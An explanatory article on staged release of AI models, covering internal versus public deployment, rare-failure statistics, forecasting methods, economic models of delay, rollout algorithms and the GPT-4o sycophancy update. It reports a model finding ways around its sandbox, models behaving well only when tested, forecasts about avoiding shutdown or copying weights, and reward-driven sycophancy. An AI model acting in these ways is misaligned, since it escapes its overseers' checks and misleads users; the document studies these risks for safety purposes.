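# Staged deployment of AI systems: fast internal learning, delayed external release and circuit breakers

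## What are fast internal learning and delayed external release?

Fast internal learning and delayed external release together form a policy for developing AI in which a company improves a model quickly in-house but delays steps that would multiply its effects, such as adding users, running more copies and widening its permissions. Internal deployment is the use of a model for practical work by the developer's own staff or systems, and external deployment is making the model available to people or organisations outside the company. Companies have left a gap between the two before. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the evaluation group Apollo Research, that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

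The idea has several sources. Some of it is established practice, since developers have often widened access to a model in steps. Some comes from researchers who want rules on which staff may use a powerful new system and for what. Economists have also modelled how fast a society should adopt a technology whose harms it does not yet know, and not all of their models support delay.

### From weights to a product

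A present-day AI model is a neural network, which is made of many simple processing units arranged in layers and connected to each other. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The weights largely determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Training sets the weights. In the first phase, pre-training, the developer feeds the network enormous quantities of text, images or sound. The network predicts, for instance, the next word in a sentence. An algorithm measures the error, calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International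 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Post-training then adjusts the weights further. One common method, reinforcement learning, rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as working code. Developers usually alternate between adjusting and testing until the model meets their specification.

During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The checkpoint stays fixed as training continues, so testers can examine it, staff can use it, and the developer can go back to it if a later version behaves worse.

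Developers turn a checkpoint into a product by adding a chat window or other interface, filters that block harmful requests and answers, web access, and software that lets the model plan and use tools. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with such parts. The same checkpoint can therefore be fairly harmless in one system and dangerous in another, depending on what the system lets it do. Developers also keep fine-tuning a model after release without repeating all of pre-training, so one version can follow another quickly.

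In "fast internal learning", "learning" refers both to training, which changes the model's weights, and to people finding out how the model behaves in use. The second can inform the first, as when staff notice a failure and engineers turn it into a new test or a new round of training.

### One model, four stages

Suppose a company has trained a model called Alder, which writes software and can work unattended for many hours. The company chooses a staged release, which means that it widens access in steps. Before each step, Alder must pass a review called a gate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses such reviews as deployment decision protocols. The reviewers may ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Real companies divide the stages differently. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier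 AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages with a safety review before each advance.

Alder starts in a research sandbox, a computing environment that restricts what a program can do to the outside world, for example by cutting off the internet or limiting which files it can open. Only the research team and its automated tests run the model. If the sandbox works, the model can access little besides practice problems and dummy files. This stage is then easy to undo, because the team can stop the job and delete the checkpoint, and nobody's work depends on the model yet.

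After the first gate, Alder goes to a few dozen engineers and later to the whole staff, and it can now reach much more. At OpenAI, employees can give a model in internal deployment access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal system may also be able to change experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Staff can sometimes rewrite the model's standing instructions. For research, companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, including harmful ones.

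The company can quickly end its staff's access to Alder because it controls the machines, but this does not undo the work Alder has already done. Code that Alder wrote stays in the repository until somebody removes it. If Alder helped prepare the training data for its successor, its influence may persist in the successor's weights, where it is much harder to find.

In the third stage, limited outside access, Alder becomes available to perhaps a few hundred security researchers, auditors and chosen customers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes one such arrangement, in which outside assessors receive model checkpoints and can study some models that the public cannot yet use. Customers usually reach a model through an interface that meters and logs their requests, while the weights stay on the company's servers. They may connect Alder to their own code or records,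 so what it can access now depends partly on them.

At this point the company can close an account, but it cannot take back what the account holder has already obtained, which may include some of the model's ability. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. Limited access slows such copying but does not rule it out.

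General release is the last stage. Anyone may now use Alder and connect it to a mailbox, a company's accounts or a hospital's records. The audience could be very large. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more. If Alder runs only on the company's servers, the company can still roll it back by returning users to an earlier version. A rollback would disrupt customers who have built their business around the new version, and it would not repair harm that has already happened.

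If the company instead publishes the weights, Alder becomes an open-weight model. Anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends suspending release when a model crosses a red line. If a model is found to be too dangerous after its weights are public, the framework offers only "ecosystem-level responses", meaning measures in the world around the model. It also lists intermediate options, such as controlled download for approved users. Controlled download is harder to reverse than hosted access because each approved user holds a copy. The developer loses the most control when the weights leave the company, which can happen before general release.

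Alder may never reach full public release. A company might keep its best model for itself, and Stix and colleagues expect that some of the most advanced systems will only ever be used inside the companies that built them. The internal-public gap is the difference, in time or capability, between the best model in use inside a company and the best one the public can use. Delaying release widens this gap unless the company also slows its internal work.

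### Amplification, outside and inside

Amplification means multiplying a model's effects by giving it more users, copies, permissions or tasks, which can happen without any change to its weights. As a made-up example, suppose Alder does something seriously damaging once in every 100,000 tasks. If fifty engineers each give it 20 tasks a day, there would be one such event about every 100 days. If ten million customers each give the same checkpoint five tasks a day, there would be 500 a day. Wider permissions increase the damage that a single event can do.

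Amplification can begin before a model has any customers, because a company can run thousands of copies for its own purposes. If 10,000 copies of Alder each carried out 100 research tasks a day, the same error rate would give ten damaging events daily before anyone outside the company had used the model. Stix and colleagues imagine a company using internal copies to go from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Their figure is hypothetical, but developers already use AI in their own work. Kwon and Casper cite a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said by January 2026 that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited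 outside oversight.

Research differs from other internal work because it produces the next model. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, because what a company does with its models today shapes which models the public will get and when. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly, which raised concern about how close the leading companies had come to that stage.

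So a company that keeps Alder away from the public has limited one form of amplification. It may have left the other entirely open.

### Delaying release, delaying a use, halting

"Slowing down" or "pausing" a model can refer to at least three different tools, and a company can use any of them without the others.

Delaying release temporarily keeps outsiders from using a model. The company might hold Alder at the staff stage for three months while it looks for faults, but nothing stops the staff from setting 10,000 copies to work on Alder's successor on the first day.

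Delaying a particular internal use removes that option. The company might let its engineers use Alder for ordinary programming but forbid its use in AI research until a waiting period has passed. A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a new model may not be used for a named purpose. The reason to single out research is speed. Stix and colleagues warn that AI systems could come to write code faster than human reviewers can properly check it. Such a rule doesn't restrict release to customers, so in principle the public could have Alder before the company's own research department did.

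A circuit breaker stops or narrows a model's activity already under way when a set condition is met, until someone decides to restart it. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI's Control Room, for example, can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. A circuit breaker works only if a person or monitoring program notices the trouble in time, whereas a delay works even against dangers that nobody has thought of, because it keeps the activity from starting. But a circuit breaker has little downside when nothing goes wrong, while the downside of a delay is the same whether or not the model is dangerous.

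OpenAI used two of these tools in 2026, when it temporarily halted training inside the company and delayed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The two tools protect against different things, so evidence that one worked is not evidence that the other did.

### Why use is both the lesson and the danger

Sandbox tests cannot reveal everything that matters, so staging takes more than testing until satisfied and then releasing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real work, and a model that behaves well only when tested will pass. Some faults appear only when people give the model real tasks with real permissions, and by then the faults can do harm.

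*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model of this dilemma in which society can learn about a technology in two ways. It can learn by doing, which is risky if the technology is irreversible, or by waiting, which delays benefits that people want sooner. The best balance depends on which way teaches society more. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that faster adoption is generally favoured if regulators discover harms mainly through real-world adoption, since waiting would teach them little.

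Fast internal learning is an attempt to learn from some real use of a model while avoiding most of the exposure that comes with external release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example involving a model trained for very long tasks. A limited group of staff used the model under monitoring and saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed, including ways around the limits of its sandbox. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. In this account, which is the company's own, staff use was informative, but it also allowed a model with unknown faults to act on them before any release.

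Lessons from internal use may also carry over only partly to the public. Employees are a small and mostly well-meaning group, and they may be using a version with fewer safeguards than the one customers will get. They can find that a model deletes files it should have left alone, but they are much less likely to learn what a determined fraudster could do with it, or what happens when a million people rely on the same bad advice in the same week.

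## Why might a delay before wide release reduce harm?

Employees miss some faults because they use a model differently from the public, and others because there are too few employees to run into rare failures. A failure that happens once in a million conversations will probably not come up in a test of ten thousand. A small public release can be large enough to reveal such a failure before it does most of the damage it would do in a wide release.

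### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of other uses. The probability of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures.

The same formula shows how little testers can conclude from a test with no failures. If they see no failure in n uses, they can calculate the failure rate p at which that result would have only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

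Suppose Alder, the invented model, causes a certain harm once in every million conversations, and full release means a billion conversations a week. Suppose also that the company has 1,000 employees who each have 50 conversations a day with Alder, five days a week.

| Stage | Conversations | Expected harms | Chance that at least one occurs | Chance of at least one report, if people report one harm in ten |
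|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | – |
| Staff use for a week | 250,000 | 0.25 | 22% | 2.5% |
| Release to 1% of the public for a week | 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% | 63% |
| Full release for a week | 1 billion | 1,000 | practically certain | practically certain |

The test will almost certainly find no harm. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to 300,000 harms a week after full release. The 1 per cent release is nearly sure to produce the harm. If the company notices it, finds the cause and fixes it before expanding the release, the public suffers about 10 harms that week instead of 1,000. If nobody is monitoring for harm, or the company finds the fault and releases the model anyway, the delay only postpones the harm.

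Multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses also helps in comparing models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that models with similar benchmark scores may differ by a factor of ten or more in expected failures at deployment scale.

### Missing reports and patient attackers

The company will not hear about every harm. If users report only one in ten, the company should expect one report from a week of the 1 per cent release, with a 37 per cent chance of none. It would have to wait three weeks for a 95 per cent chance of at least one report, and should expect about 30 harms in that time. A single report may also be a false alarm, and the company would need separate statistical tests to tell the difference during a live rollout.

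When harms are under-reported, staging reduces the harm done after the first report rather than before it. If users report one harm in ten, the company should expect ten harms up to and including the first one it hears about, however many people have the model. A full release reaches that point in under two hours and a 1 per cent release in a week. If the company then needs a week to understand and act on the report, the small release causes about ten more harms in that time and the full release about a thousand. If it could reliably fix the fault within an hour, the full release would cause only about six more. So staging is worth most when the company responds slowly or the harm takes time to be noticed. It does little about a harm so severe that even one case is too many.

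Deliberate misuse is harder to deal with. The calculation treats the first 1 per cent of users as a random sample of the public, but a fraudster who has found a way to exploit Alder has reason to hold back until the model is widely available. If all of the harm came from such people, the small release would show none of it. After 10 million clean conversations, the company would use the rule of three to conclude that full release would cause at most 300 harms a week, when it would actually cause 1,000. Waiting longer would not help, because the sample would still leave out the people who cause the harm. The company can hire specialists to attack the model during the small release (red-teaming), but it then relies on them to anticipate the criminals' methods.

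### Forecasting failures in the laboratory

Developers would need small releases less if they could measure very rare failures beforehand. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, a range that includes the probability of Alder's fault. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to estimate these probabilities by extrapolation.

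*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that the model refuses on nearly every attempt may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The paper calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it even for prompts that look safe, so when every prompt in a set passes, they can still learn how close each came to failing.

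The method tracks how the highest elicitation probability rises as more prompts are tested. In a hypothetical example, the worst prompt in a typical hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a typical thousand has one of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and write S(ψ) for the share of prompts that score above ψ. They fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores and extend it to make the forecast. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line in the tail.

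They tested this on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, mostly with Claude models from 2024. For each substance they generated 100,000 prompts, enough to check the forecasts against actual results. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. Still, the method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

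The forecasts were better for the share of prompts that would produce the harmful content more often than some threshold. They were off by a factor of about six or seven on average, even though almost no prompt in the test had crossed the threshold. Jones and colleagues also asked a model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying its weights elsewhere, under many standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

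A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding where to look, but less so for deciding whether to release, which may depend on whether to expect 100 harms a week or 1,000. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, whereas going from 10,000 test conversations to a billion is a factor of 100,000. The straight line may not hold that far out. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that it fails for several common distributions, and that the forecast may be far too low when a kind of task is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear after release.

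The method is also circular. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that it needs access to the distribution of inputs after deployment, which nobody has for a new model that people may use in new ways. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing prompts from earlier usage or from a small beta test. With a beta test, developers still need a small release, but they can learn more from it, since they could use ten million conversations to estimate the risk of failures much rarer than the ones that occurred.

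Another approach is to make a model fail more often, count the failures, and estimate the original rate from that count. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, shift a model along the direction in which safety training had changed it, so that it misbehaves more. With about 1,000 labelled runs and an unlabelled scan that takes little compute, they estimated failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 for versions of a small open model. Direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of runs. Alder's fault is ten times rarer than the lowest rate they estimated. Methods of this kind can also go wrong without warning, because the altered model may hardly ever produce some type of failure that the original does produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how the estimate can then become wildly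 unstable or collapse.

Replaying old conversations with a new model is the closest thing to a trial release without the public, and OpenAI has tested it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares the predicted and actual rates of bad behaviour in 60 cases from three GPT-5 releases and finds a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered its forecasts for 20 kinds of behaviour in advance. When a rate changed by half or more, replaying predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For smaller changes, assuming that the old rate would hold was usually more accurate than replaying.

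This is good evidence that developers can learn a lot about ordinary conversation without exposing anyone to a new model. The evidence is weaker for a model like Alder, which works with tools for hours. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes such work as the hardest case, because realistic behaviour depends on files, connected accounts and network services outside the conversation. Old conversations also include only what people asked of older models.

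### When does waiting teach?

Two economic models reach opposite conclusions about delay because they make different assumptions about how society learns of a technology's harms.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector decides when to replace an old technology with a new, faster-growing one. With probability μ, the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is going to happen, it arrives at a random time, at a rate of λ per year. A sector that has adopted the technology by then has a probability η of being unable to give it up. For example, a school system might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

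In this model, each year without a disaster makes one less likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability μ changes at the rate dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ). A sector should adopt the technology once the extra output it would gain today exceeds its expected loss from being stuck with it, which is proportional to μ × λ × η. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should adopt first, and the riskier ones should follow as μ falls.

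Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives, and an even chance that a sector cannot switch back to the old technology. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because, in the model, the damage grows with the technology's capability, and a short delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefit lies far in the future.

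The result depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's stated assumption that the disaster arrives, and society learns about it, at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Society therefore learns as much by waiting as by using the technology, and waiting is safer. But with their numbers, this learning is very slow. Three months without a disaster would lower its probability from 20 per cent to 19.8 per cent, and a full year to only 19.2 per cent. The model therefore supports spreading adoption over decades, but it supports a delay of a few months only for harms that would come to light much faster.

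Gans changes the assumption about learning. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of the market that has adopted the technology, so nobody learns about the harm if nobody adopts.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and that the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. There is a 28 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 per period. Adopting now has an expected value of 1 − 0.28 × 4 = −0.12 in the first period, so a planner who could never learn whether the technology is harmful would not adopt it. But full adoption reveals whether it is harmful. If the planner can then withdraw a harmful technology, the second period has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.72 × 1 = 0.65, for a total of 0.53, so the small expected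 loss in the first period is worth taking.

If b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the weight on the second period, full adoption is worthwhile when b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b ≥ 0, or equivalently when μ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). The January 2024 draft of the paper has a minus sign in the denominator, but the derivation below the formula gives a plus sign.

Now suppose a laboratory could find the harm without any adoption. If it never missed a real harm, the planner could wait one period, avoid the loss of 0.12 and keep the whole 0.65, so delay would be better. With these numbers, immediate adoption is better again once the laboratory's chance of catching a real harm falls below about 84 per cent. The best policy can therefore change with the quality of the tests, even if the danger of the technology stays the same.

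The best release plan also depends on whether the planner can withdraw the technology later. If withdrawal is impossible, full adoption in the same example has an expected value of −0.23 and no adoption has a value of zero. Adopting in 40 per cent of the market first, and expanding only if no harm appears, is slightly better than either, with an expected value of about 0.03.

### How much a small release can reveal

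Gans's model probably understates how much a small release can reveal about faults like Alder's. It assumes that a 1 per cent release has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the harm. In the worked example, the chance of at least one report was 63 per cent after a week, because 1 per cent of a billion conversations is ten million. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, instead model the chance of learning as rising steeply with the first users and then flattening out. They conclude that when the risk is very uncertain and release is reversible, a regulator should require a limited test and then use the results to approve or withdraw the model. If the first release is irreversible, the regulator cannot act on the results, so it should simply allow or forbid the release.

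In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) favours a similar approach, with small experiments instead of a pause, while the damage can still be limited. Acemoglu and Lensman also mention experiments in a few sectors as a subject for further work. The disagreement between the models is therefore narrower than their headline results suggest.

This compromise does not work for harms that arise only when nearly everyone uses a technology. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks innocuous in the short term but has broader effects on behaviour once it is deployed. Giving Alder to one student in a hundred will not show how schools change when every student has it. For harms like these, a small release that goes well is hardly evidence that a wide one will be safe, and a company could pass through every stage and discover the problem only at the end.

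### Giving society time to adapt

Developers justify releasing models to the public early and often, a practice usually called iterative deployment, partly by what they learn from it. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the only way to address AI's risks appropriately is "to ship product and learn". This is essentially Gans's assumption, and it is only as strong as the claim that laboratories and limited tests would miss important risks.

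The other part is that if models improve in public by small steps, people can adjust to each one before the next arrives. A bank that encounters crude imitations of its customers' voices can change how it verifies callers before the imitations become perfect. Schools can rewrite their exams, and legislators can see the technology they are regulating. In Gans's model, such preparations reduce d, the damage that a harmful technology does. He lists education, social security, tools against misinformation and better cybersecurity among the possible investments.

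This argument supports gradual release but counts against long secrecy. Suppose a company keeps two generations of Alder to itself and then releases the third. Even if it has tested that model very carefully, the public still faces the whole jump at once. Widening access to one model slowly is a different policy from keeping the steps between models small, and a long delay can help with slow access while making the steps between released models larger.

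It is less clear how much adaptation happens in practice. Banks can change a procedure in weeks, but schools and legislatures often take years, and new models may arrive every few months. Criminals adapt too, and early release gives them time to practise. The three economic models don't settle this question, because release itself doesn't make society better at coping in any of them.

Developers also have a bias toward moving quickly, because they earn money from release and do not bear all of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman find that this leads private companies to move faster than is best for society, as do Guerreiro and colleagues. Giving defenders the model first, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Project Glasswing, allows some adaptation with less exposure.

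### What experts thought of staged deployment

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts to judge 27 safety measures, including "deploying powerful models in stages". The measure would also require a developer to go through the stages before publishing a model's weights.

The researchers approached 303 people and received 76 complete responses. The respondents worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They rated how much each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety, such as weapons, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

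In their comments, supporters of staging said that it would let developers observe real effects on a smaller scale, catch unforeseen risks early and adapt their safeguards before full release. Several pointed out that other industries already do this. Critics raised many of the problems described above, including that some risks emerge only with more users or more varied ones, and that bad actors could wait for full deployment. Some added that staging does little if the developer will eventually publish the weights. Individual experts worried that staging could create inequality between those with early access and everyone else, or give false assurance if the early stages missed a major risk.

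These are opinions, and the sample leaned towards people likely to favour precaution. Only 8 per cent of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17 per cent of those approached. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that each measure would be legally required, well executed and competently supervised, and did not ask them to weigh its drawbacks. The main drawback of this measure is delay, so the survey leaves out much of what is needed to judge it.

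Even under these generous assumptions, staged deployment was not among the study's eight recommended priorities. Incident reporting and security information sharing was one of them, and 70 to 91 per cent of experts, depending on the risk, agreed that it would be effective. The two measures work better together than the ranking suggests. In the Alder example, if users reported every harm instead of one in ten, the chance of hearing about the fault within a week of the 1 per cent release would rise from 63 per cent to over 99.99 per cent.

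## How can a frequently updated model be released in steps?

To give a new version of a model to 1 per cent of its users, a company has to run it alongside the old one and control who gets which. A program called a router can control this by keeping a table of each version's share of traffic and passing each user's requests to one version. It might send 99 per cent of users to the public version of Alder, the invented model, and 1 per cent to a newer checkpoint, called the candidate. Engineers can retrain the next candidate every night without affecting the public, because the public version doesn't change until somebody replaces it.

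The company can then release a candidate by changing a number in the table, and can withdraw it the same way if it has kept the old version ready to run. It also has to store the standing instructions, filters and tool settings that go with each set of weights, because restoring the old weights with the new instructions would give users an untested combination.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the candidate receives copies of live requests, but users see only the public version's answers. The company stores and compares both sets of answers. The method may also be useful in medicine. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper lists "shadow deployment"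 among the kinds of evidence a maker might offer, along with tests on past patient data and full clinical studies. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* describes shadow deployment as operating a device without letting its output affect care.

Shadow mode resembles replaying old conversations, but it uses today's requests, including things people have only just started to ask. It can also show whether the candidate can handle real traffic. Nobody can read millions of answers, so a company would have to rely mostly on automatic graders to judge them, and these tend to find the faults their designers had in mind.

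Shadow mode also can't show how people respond to the candidate. If the candidate gives bad advice, the user never sees it, and their next message responds to the public version's answer. Models that take actions are even harder to test this way. If a customer asks Alder to reorganise a database, the shadow copy must not touch the real database. The company can give it a duplicate, which may be expensive, or stop it at its first action and record what it was about to do, which reveals little about a task that takes hours.

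### From a trial group to half of all users

The next step is to release the candidate to a small group of users. The company can ask for volunteers, who know they are testing something and can explain its faults, but who are probably keener and more expert than most users. Or it can run an A/B test, in which it gives the candidate to users chosen at random and compares them with those who still have the old version. Because the groups differ only by chance and by the version they use, a large enough difference in their behaviour is evidence that the candidate caused it.

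If the trial goes well, the company has to decide how fast to expand it. *SQR* (short for speed, quality and risk; Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes a method for this from LinkedIn, which was running more than 5,000 experiments a year. When LinkedIn's staff chose the steps themselves, they used more than 300 different sequences in one year and spent about six days on each step, whether it covered 5 per cent of users or 50 per cent.

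A short test on a large share of users can be safer than a long test on a small share. In one of their examples, a change lowers revenue by 1 per cent, which is too little to detect at a 10 per cent share even after two weeks. At a 50 per cent share, two days are enough. The slow test is equivalent to exposing all users for 1.4 days (10 per cent of 14) and the fast test to exposing them for one day (50 per cent of two), so the slow test loses more money.

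SQR therefore treats the early steps, which are meant to limit damage, differently from the step that measures the effect. If a share q of users has the candidate, the variance of the measured difference between the two groups is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). This is smallest when q is 50 per cent, and about five times as large when q is 5 per cent. Xu and colleagues recommend getting to 50 per cent as soon as the risk looks small, then staying there for at least a week, because a shorter test would over-represent heavy users. After that, the company can optionally pause briefly above 50 per cent to see whether its servers cope, and leave perhaps 5 per cent of users on the old version for a month or more to see whether the effect lasts.

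### The algorithm

On the way up, LinkedIn uses shares of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent. The risk of moving to a share q is

R(q) = |δ| × g(r) × h(q)

Here δ is the relative change in a metric among affected users, and r is the proportion of users affected. The functions g and h replace very small values of r and q with a fixed minimum and leave other values unchanged, so that a terrible change doesn't count as safe merely because it reaches few people. Each metric has a tolerance τ, the most that one experiment may shift it in a day, and the share may grow to q only if R(q) ≤ τ.

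Suppose a candidate version of Alder makes people 2 per cent less likely to finish a task, it affects all users, and the tolerance is 0.4 per cent. The risk at a 10 per cent share is 0.02 × 1 × 0.10, or 0.2 per cent, but at 25 per cent it is 0.5 per cent, which exceeds the tolerance. The algorithm picks the largest tolerable share, so it would raise the share from 1 per cent straight to 10.

In practice the company has only an estimate of δ, which becomes more precise as data arrive. For each possible share, the algorithm therefore compares two hypotheses, that the risk is tolerable and that it is too high. It calculates how well the data fit each one and weights the result by what the engineers expected beforehand. Each day it then does one of the following:

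1. If the evidence favours "too high" by more than 100 to 1 at every share, it recommends against going further.
2. If the evidence favours "tolerable" by more than 5 to 1 at some share, it recommends the largest such share.
3. If neither is true, it waits a day and repeats the comparison.
4. If it has no verdict after seven days, it assumes that there is no effect and recommends going up.

LinkedIn watches more than a hundred metrics in most experiments, and a few will look bad by chance, so the algorithm requires stronger evidence before a single metric can block a change. It recommends a larger share only if no metric blocks the change and about 80 per cent look tolerable.

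Xu and colleagues replayed the algorithm on 484 past experiments. In 58 per cent of them, it recommended a larger share after one day at 5 per cent, and a full week of data never reversed that recommendation. When they replayed the whole increase, 71 per cent of the experiments reached a 50 per cent share, in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. This is better evidence of speed than of safety, because the sample included only experiments that had run at 50 per cent for at least a week. It therefore left out any change so bad that staff had stopped it earlier.

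### Why repeated checks need a sequential test

The stated error rate of an ordinary statistical test holds only if people look at the data once. If two versions are identical, a test at the usual 5 per cent level will give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the company repeats the test every day as data accumulate, and acts on the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm within a week is about 17 per cent. It keeps rising with further checks, because each one can produce a false alarm. Repeated checking can also make a release less safe. If a company checks every day whether the risk is low enough, and expands the release on the first favourable result, a harmful candidate has a new chance to pass every day.

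The statistician Abraham Wald first studied sequential tests, which allow repeated checks as data come in. These tests divide the probability of all the data so far if one hypothesis is true by their probability if a second hypothesis is true. If the second hypothesis is true, this ratio has an expected value of 1 at every point. Because the ratio is never negative, the probability that it exceeds 20 at any given time is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise, its expected value would be above 1. A theorem shows that the probability of the ratio ever exceeding 20 is also at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks.

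Xu and colleagues calculated that SQR's 5 to 1 threshold limits the chance of accepting an overly risky change to 1 in 5, and that its 100 to 1 threshold limits the chance of blocking a tolerable one to 1 in 100. They favored speed over caution because LinkedIn had other ways to find bad experiments quickly. The 1 in 5 limit does not cover the seven-day rule, which lets through any risky change that the data have not yet shown to be too risky.

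These settings may be reasonable for a website where a bad week means lost revenue. For a model that could do serious harm, a company would want something closer to the reverse, requiring strong evidence to expand the release and only weak evidence to stop it. Even then, a sequential test works on averages, and a fault that appears once in a million conversations would hardly change any of LinkedIn's metrics. The company would need to look for such faults separately.

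### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and ran a small trial, but still had to withdraw the update within days of its release. OpenAI described what happened briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

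OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

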